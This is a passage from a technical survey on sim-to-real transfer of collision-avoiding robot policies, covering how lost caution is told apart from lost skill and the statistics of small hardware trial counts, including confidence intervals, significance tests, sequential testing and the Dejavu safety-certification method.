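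When researchers trace a collision to its cause, they sometimes find that caution had little to do with it. *DevGRU* (2026) describes a robot that headed for a wall because errors in its estimated position had built up. *ObjectReact* (2025) describes real collisions caused by a policy trained to take the shortest path, which left little room for error beside obstacles. Training had never given that robot a reason to keep a margin, so it hadn't lost its caution in transfer. Both cases would add to a count of collisions on hardware, but neither shows that a learned limit failed to transfer.

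The mix of failure causes can also change between simulation and hardware. *Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (2025) lists up to three causes for each failed run of a robot that reads signs and uses directions from people. In real buildings, wrong and missed detections together made up 60% of the causes, and the planner and controller accounted for none. In simulation, detections made up 43%, and planner or controller failures were the largest single cause, at 29%. An engineer who had studied only the simulated failures would have started by fixing the planner. However, the real-world percentages fit a total of only 15 causes, which may come from as few as five failed runs.

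*Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) classifies failed robot runs by a rule that could be adapted to caution. The researchers read each run from the beginning, found the first error that the robot never recovered from, and labelled it by the smallest change that would have prevented it. For a collision, a wider margin or a slower approach would point to a lack of caution, faster braking to a lack of skill, and a better view of the obstacle to a perception problem. However, several of these changes would often have prevented the same collision, and there is no common scale for comparing the size of a slower approach with that of faster braking. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are a matter of judgement, and that their records show what the program measured, which may differ from what happened.

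Software can group failures without human labels. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) applied such a method to simulated indoor collisions and found clusters for thin protruding objects, featureless surfaces and misjudged narrow gaps. Some matched failure types that people had identified by hand in earlier work. Most of these clusters describe what the robot hit. Finding out whether the robot would also have hit it if trained without a collision penalty still requires running the task-only policy.

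### Is caution just another skill?

One objection is that the distinction between lost caution and lost skill is artificial. To stop before a wall, a robot must see it, judge the distance and brake hard enough, and these are all skills. On this view, a robot that does them badly lacks skill, whatever behaviour its training penalised.

The definition used here doesn't depend on caution feeling like a different kind of ability. It concerns what the penalty changed, and the four tests measure that change. But they can still misattribute a failure. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 metres per second. In simulation it starts braking 1 metre away, slows at 3 metres per second squared and stops with 33 centimetres to spare. There are two ways it could hit the wall on hardware:

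| Invented figures | Starts braking | Slows at | Speed at the wall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes at the same point, but weakly | 1 m away | 1.5 m/s² | 1 m/s |
| Brakes too late, at full strength | 0.5 m away | 3 m/s² | 1 m/s |

A robot that has lost caution and brakes too late can hit a wall at the same speed as one that starts braking on time but has weak brakes. If the task-only policy never brakes for walls, weak brakes make no difference to it, so the benefit of caution shrinks in both cases and the four tests would count both as lost caution. A log of where braking started would distinguish them, so the tests work best alongside such logs.

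Caution can help even when the brakes are weak, because a careful driver who noticed the problem would start braking earlier. A policy can do the same only if it has some information about its brakes. In the tests on an oily floor, the ABS and OCR monitors switched to the same recovery policy, so the robot could brake and turn equally well with either. But only OCR estimated recent slipping, and it prevented far more collisions.

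Other hardware tests, including those of SPiDR on the Go1, also found that caution changed separately from skill. The KUKA arm that kept learning from reward alone got slightly closer to its targets but started to hit its joint limits. If caution were only skill, the extra training should have made the arm safer, or at least no less safe.

In other tests, caution and skill were hard to separate. FORGE's force penalty improved both. Azad and colleagues rewarded their drone for pointing its camera along its path. That reward is meant to prevent crashes, but it doesn't penalise harm, so under the definition used here it counts as training skill. They also penalised speed near obstacles, which counts as training caution. A different definition could reasonably put the reward and the penalty in the same category.

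A more direct test is to look inside the policy for signs that a collision is coming. Pham and colleagues tried this in simulation with published navigation agents. At each decision they recorded how evenly the agent's scores were spread over its options, how far the best option was ahead of the second, and how likely the agent was to stop. These measures were poor predictors of contact within the next three moves, and the depth image and the record of recent blocked moves did better. The team examined only the scores, so the network could still hold information about the danger in deeper layers without it affecting the agent's choice of move.

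## What small numbers of hardware trials can show

The difference between two collision rates is of little use if each rate comes from a handful of runs, which is common on hardware. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which develops statistical tests for comparing robot policies, notes that studies of robot arms often run only 10 to 60 trials and often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Tan and colleagues repeated ten simulated flights with their real drone, and it never entered an obstacle. A drone that enters an obstacle on 10% of its flights would still have a 35% chance of completing ten flights without entering one.

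### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction p of its runs, and that one run has no effect on the next. The chance of a clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a clean record rules out any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

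For ten runs, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the true failure rate could still be 26%.

| Clean runs in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred runs without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. For ten runs the shortcut gives 30%, which is a little too high.

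Kadian and colleagues took about 40 hours to complete 405 physical runs with a LoCoBot. At that pace, 299 runs would take about 30 hours and 2,995 would take nearly 300. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 runs if the robot never fails, but 473 if it fails once.

Published lower bounds on a success rate can differ because some intervals are one-sided and others two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives 86.1%, while *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives 83.2% because it uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025.

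### Intervals for the recorded counts

Once a robot has failed at least once, the count needs an interval with two ends. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Many researchers put the observed rate inside the square root instead, which makes the margin too small near 0% and 100%. *JaxRobotarium* (2025), which trains teams of robots in simulation and runs them on hardware, lists several hardware success rates as 1.0 ± 0.0. It also lists a rate of 0.8 ± 0.18, a margin that matches one standard error for five trials, √(0.8 × 0.2/5), without the factor of 1.96. If the perfect scores also came from five trials each, their Wilson intervals would run from 57% to 100%. Ten successes out of ten have a Wilson interval of 72% to 100%, according to a table of every possible result from ten trials in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

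Here are the Wilson intervals for some of the hardware counts from earlier sections.

| Hardware test | Successes | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TurtleBot4 with ordinary training, Wang and colleagues | 0 of 15 | 0–20% |
| TurtleBot4 with the full collision-aware method | 12 of 15 | 55–93% |
| Event-camera drone among poles and boxes, Ou and colleagues | 5 of 5 | 57–100% |
| The same drone in a compact arena | 4 of 6 | 30–90% |
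| Drone circuit, Tan and colleagues | 11 of 12 legs | 65–99% |
| Drone dodging a foam ball indoors, He, Liu and colleagues | 43 of 50 | 74–93% |

The results from five and six flights could have come from almost any drone, from a poor one to an excellent one. Fifty flights give an interval 19 points wide, and halving that width would take about 200 flights.

### Which differences survive

Overlapping intervals don't show whether two results differ. Fisher's exact test holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates how often chance alone would split them between the two groups at least as unevenly as the trials did.

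| Comparison on hardware | Successes | How often chance gives so wide a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TurtleBot4, full method against ordinary training | 12 and 0 of 15 | 1 time in 95,000 |
| TurtleBot4, full method against two stages without collision estimates | 12 and 4 of 15 | 1 in 110 |
| TurtleBot4, two stages without collision estimates against ordinary training | 4 and 0 of 15 | 1 in 10 |
| FORGE, gear, with and without the force penalty | 44 and 33 of 45 | 1 in 600 |
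| FORGE, peg, with and without the force penalty | 38 and 32 of 45 | 1 in 5 |
| Go1 quadruped, with and without the ABS monitor, runs without a collision | 29 and 23 of 30 | 1 in 20 |
| Drone indoors, tennis ball against foam ball | 47 and 43 of 50 | 1 in 3 |

The TurtleBot4's 80-point gain is too large to be luck. Combining the two intervals puts the true gain between about 48 and 93 points, well above the 7 points that the same method gained in simulation. But part of that gain probably came from the added laser. Training alone accounts only for the rise from 0 to 4, a gap that chance would produce one time in ten. The well-established result is therefore the combined effect of learned caution and better sensing.

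He, Liu and colleagues saw tracking being lost, so they may be right that this lowered the foam ball's scores, but the scores are weak evidence. Even with the indoor and outdoor flights pooled, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the foam ball's failure rate and that of the other two objects about one time in ten.

Comparing several policies makes a lucky result more likely. Wang and colleagues tested four versions on the TurtleBot4, which makes six possible pairs. The simplest correction divides the 5% allowance for false alarms by six, so each pair needs a p-value of at most 1 in 120. The difference between 12 and 4 narrowly misses that threshold. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking several robot policies, recovers some of the ability to detect real differences that this correction loses, by moving the allowance between comparisons as results come in.

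Detecting small differences takes many more trials. *Physical AI* estimates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, for a test that detects a real difference 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 435 trials per policy to tell a 10% collision rate from a 5% one, and about 4,700 to tell 1% from 0.5%.

### Why the true uncertainty is wider

All these figures assume independent trials. The 40 attempts that Chane-Sane and colleagues made at each Solo-12 obstacle with each version of the policy came from only four training runs. If one training run produced a policy with a bad habit, all ten of its attempts share it. The standard correction is

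effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of attempts per training run and r is how strongly their outcomes are correlated. With an invented r of 0.3, the 40 attempts are worth about 11. The reward-tracking version's success rate on the sideways stairs, 42.5%, would then have an interval of 19–70% instead of 29–58%. The other version's 85% on the same stairs is clearly better if all 40 attempts are independent, but the gap is borderline if they are worth only 11.

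Repeated trials with the same person may also be correlated. In ContactRL's 360 handovers, the force never reached 10 newtons. If the handovers are independent, the rate of exceeding that force is below about 0.8%, with 95% confidence. But the trials involved only 12 volunteers, who did 30 handovers each. If the force depends mainly on how a person holds out a hand, the sample size is effectively 12, and at the same confidence level up to 22% of people could be of a kind that the trials didn't include.

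The drone in Tan and colleagues' study flew its 12 legs as one continuous circuit, so it began each leg with the position and speed it had at the end of the previous one. A disturbance on one leg could affect the next.

Researchers also choose the scenes, so an interval describes how often the robot would fail in those scenes. *FlashNav* (2026) tested its navigation policies on four robots, with five runs each in one static scene per robot, and all 20 runs reached the goal. In simulation, policies trained the same way succeeded on about 91% of tasks in an unfamiliar map, and at that rate 20 runs would all succeed only 15% of the time. The real scenes may have been easier. If the outcome depends mainly on the scene, the test has only four results, and four successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

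More runs in the same rooms don't reveal failures that happen only in other rooms. If a policy always fails in a quarter of all rooms, a test in three rooms picked at random will miss every one of those rooms 42% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged Sensor Guided Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that a wheeled Limo Pro robot succeeded on 60% of indoor trials and 40% of outdoor ones. With only ten trials in total, that must mean three successes out of five indoors and two out of five outdoors, a difference of one run. The paper calls the test a proof of concept. Most failures were collisions with obstacles that were not in the policy's training, such as a small square curb. The same policy would probably have scored higher on a course without a curb.

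Damage to the robot can bias the measured breakage rate in either direction. Suppose a policy breaks its robot on 10% of runs, and the team stops testing at the first breakage. If it breaks on run n and the team reports a rate of 1/n, the reported rate will average 26%, because early breakages give very high rates. If the team instead repairs the robot after each breakage and excludes the broken run as a hardware fault, it will report zero. A careless policy is also likely to get fewer runs than a careful one, which leaves the widest confidence interval on the policy that most needs testing.

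Rare, severe events may matter more than all the others together. For example, a delivery robot might scuff furniture on 1 trip in 20, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and knock a person over on 1 trip in 1,000, causing 1,000 units. The average harm per trip would be 0.05 units from scuffs and 1 unit from falls, so falls would account for 95% of the total. A 20-trip test would probably include a scuff, but would have only about a 2% chance of including a fall.

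### Getting more from the same runs

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) criticises papers that give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success. It recommends reporting these details, adding other measures, running a statistical analysis and describing the failures in words. In its example with 20 trials per policy, an 18-point gap in success still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy is better. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, notes that the 2024 paper sets no minimum number of trials. The review also describes a stricter protocol from the TRI LBM Team, which makes 50 blind hardware runs in random order for each combination of task, policy and condition.

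A team can also record more than pass or fail. According to the same review, a sequential test on graded scores cuts hardware trials by about 45%, and a gap that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish takes 18 with a continuous score. Caution can often be scored this way, since force sensors measure contact force and motion capture measures clearance. A drone that clears every pillar by 2 centimetres has the same collision count as one that clears them by 60, but measuring clearance distinguishes the two in a few flights. The score has to track the danger, though. A score based on FORGE's mean force, for example, would have missed the force peaks.

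Starting two policies from identical positions reduces the effect of luck on the comparison, because both face the same easy and hard cases. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) did this with a robot arm in 45 matched episodes, where one policy succeeded in 29 and the other in 24. The first solved 10 episodes that the second failed, and the second solved 5 that the first failed. Both had the same result in the other 30, so those episodes don't help to separate them. If the policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5 would occur 30% of the time. In simulation the split was 10 to 2, and one at least that uneven would occur 4% of the time. The evidence for a difference was therefore fairly strong in simulation but weak on the arm.

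Stopping early can also save runs, but ordinary tests aren't designed for it. If a researcher compares two equally good policies at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Adding runs after a disappointing result also raises it. *Sequential tests* use a stricter threshold from the start so that the researcher can check after every run. In numerical experiments, STEP, the sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. That figure is not a comparison with a fixed-size test. Fewer runs also give a careless policy fewer chances to hit something.

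### Adding simulated runs to real ones

A team can also make thousands of simulated runs and use a few real ones to correct them. A different 2026 paper with the main title *Beyond Binary Success*, which presents a framework called MetaFine for testing fine manipulation, draws a large set of test situations at random and runs the policy on hardware in a few of them. The estimate is then

real rate ≈ average in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired runs

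Suppose a simulated robot collides on 10% of 1,000 trips. The team runs 40 other trips both in simulation and in reality, and the robot collides on 4 in simulation and 8 in reality. The estimated real collision rate is 10% + (8 − 4)/40 = 20%.

The number of real trips saved depends on whether simulation and reality agree trip by trip. If the four simulated collisions happened on trips that also ended in a real collision, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points. Matching that without the simulator would take 68 real trips, so the method saves 28. If the simulated collisions all fell on other trips, the standard error is 8.6 points, which is worse than the 6.3 points from ignoring the simulator.

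*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) also describes a method meant to give a narrow interval around a policy's average real performance. Such methods estimate one policy's rate and are not designed to compare two. They also help little in detecting a hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as an oily floor, because only the real runs can reveal it. Ten real runs without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26% from that hazard.

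### Approving a policy before it runs

A team might prefer not to run an untested policy at all. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, dated November 2026, Tangri and Calliess present Dejavu, a method that judges a new policy using only runs of an older policy already known to be safe. It works like this:

1. The engineer trains a candidate in simulation, starting from the old policy and penalising large departures from it, and then freezes it.
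2. The robot carries on with the old policy and records the cost at every step.
3. For each recorded action, the test divides the candidate's probability of taking that action by the old policy's. If the old policy brakes hard 20% of the time in some situation and the candidate would do so 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.5. The test multiplies the ratios up to each step, caps the product at about 2.7 and uses it to weight the cost. The weighted total estimates what the candidate would have cost.
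4. The test then makes a series of bets that the candidate's average cost is under the limit. It starts with a capital of 1 and after each run multiplies it by 1 + b(m − Y), where Y is the run's weighted cost on a scale from 0 to 1, m is the limit on the same scale and b is the size of the bet.
5. If the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed error rate, the candidate replaces the old policy. If the data budget runs out first, or success looks unlikely, the engineer keeps the old policy and reuses its runs to test the next candidate.

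If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the capital can't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the engineer checks. With invented values of m = 0.3 and b = 0.7, each run with a cost of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.14, so 23 such runs are enough for approval. A single run with a cost of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.58, which cancels the gains from about four of the 0.1-cost runs.

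The largest possible bet, b = 1/(1 − m), gives the same result as the formula for clean records. Each clean run multiplies the capital by 1/(1 − m), so the capital reaches 20 when (1 − m)ⁿ falls to 0.05. But one run with the maximum cost would reduce the capital to zero, so Dejavu bets at most half as much. For a limit of 1%, betting half the maximum takes 595 clean runs instead of 299.

Dejavu spreads its error allowance over a long series of tests in shrinking portions of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which never add up to more than the whole. In the experiments, the stated chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including a 2.5% chance that the first policy was unsafe.

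The guarantee assumes that costs have a known maximum, that the first policy is safe, and that nobody trained or chose the candidate using the runs that test it. The runs must be independent, with the same distribution of starting positions and unchanging physics. The old policy must also act partly at random, with some chance of taking any action the candidate might take, so a robot that always takes its policy's single best action provides no usable ratios.

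Another assumption of the theorem is that the cap on the weights never takes effect. Tangri and Calliess measure this by the average share of the weight that survives the cap, which should be 1. It was 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 on their three benchmarks. Removing weight makes the estimate of the candidate's cost too low, so Dejavu could approve an unsafe policy. If the lost weight on the first benchmark were spread evenly over the steps, their formula would allow an underestimate of up to 20, against a cost limit of 5. That is a worst case, and the policies that Dejavu approved did meet their limits, but the theorem doesn't strictly cover those experiments because the cap took effect.

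All three benchmarks are simulations, of a running robot with a speed limit, a point robot that must avoid hazards, and a small grid with icy tiles. The "production" version of each is a second simulation with less favourable settings, such as stronger motors or, for the point robot, a one-step delay. SPiDR also stayed within the limits but earned less reward, and choosing its penalty weight took some runs in the production environments.

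Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps on the running robot. At Solo-12's rate of 50 steps per second, that is 53 hours of continuous running. A warehouse fleet already at work could accumulate those hours in a day or two, but a laboratory with one fragile quadruped would struggle to. On the two robot benchmarks, certifying the first policy alone took 256 runs, more than the total in most of the hardware tests described here.
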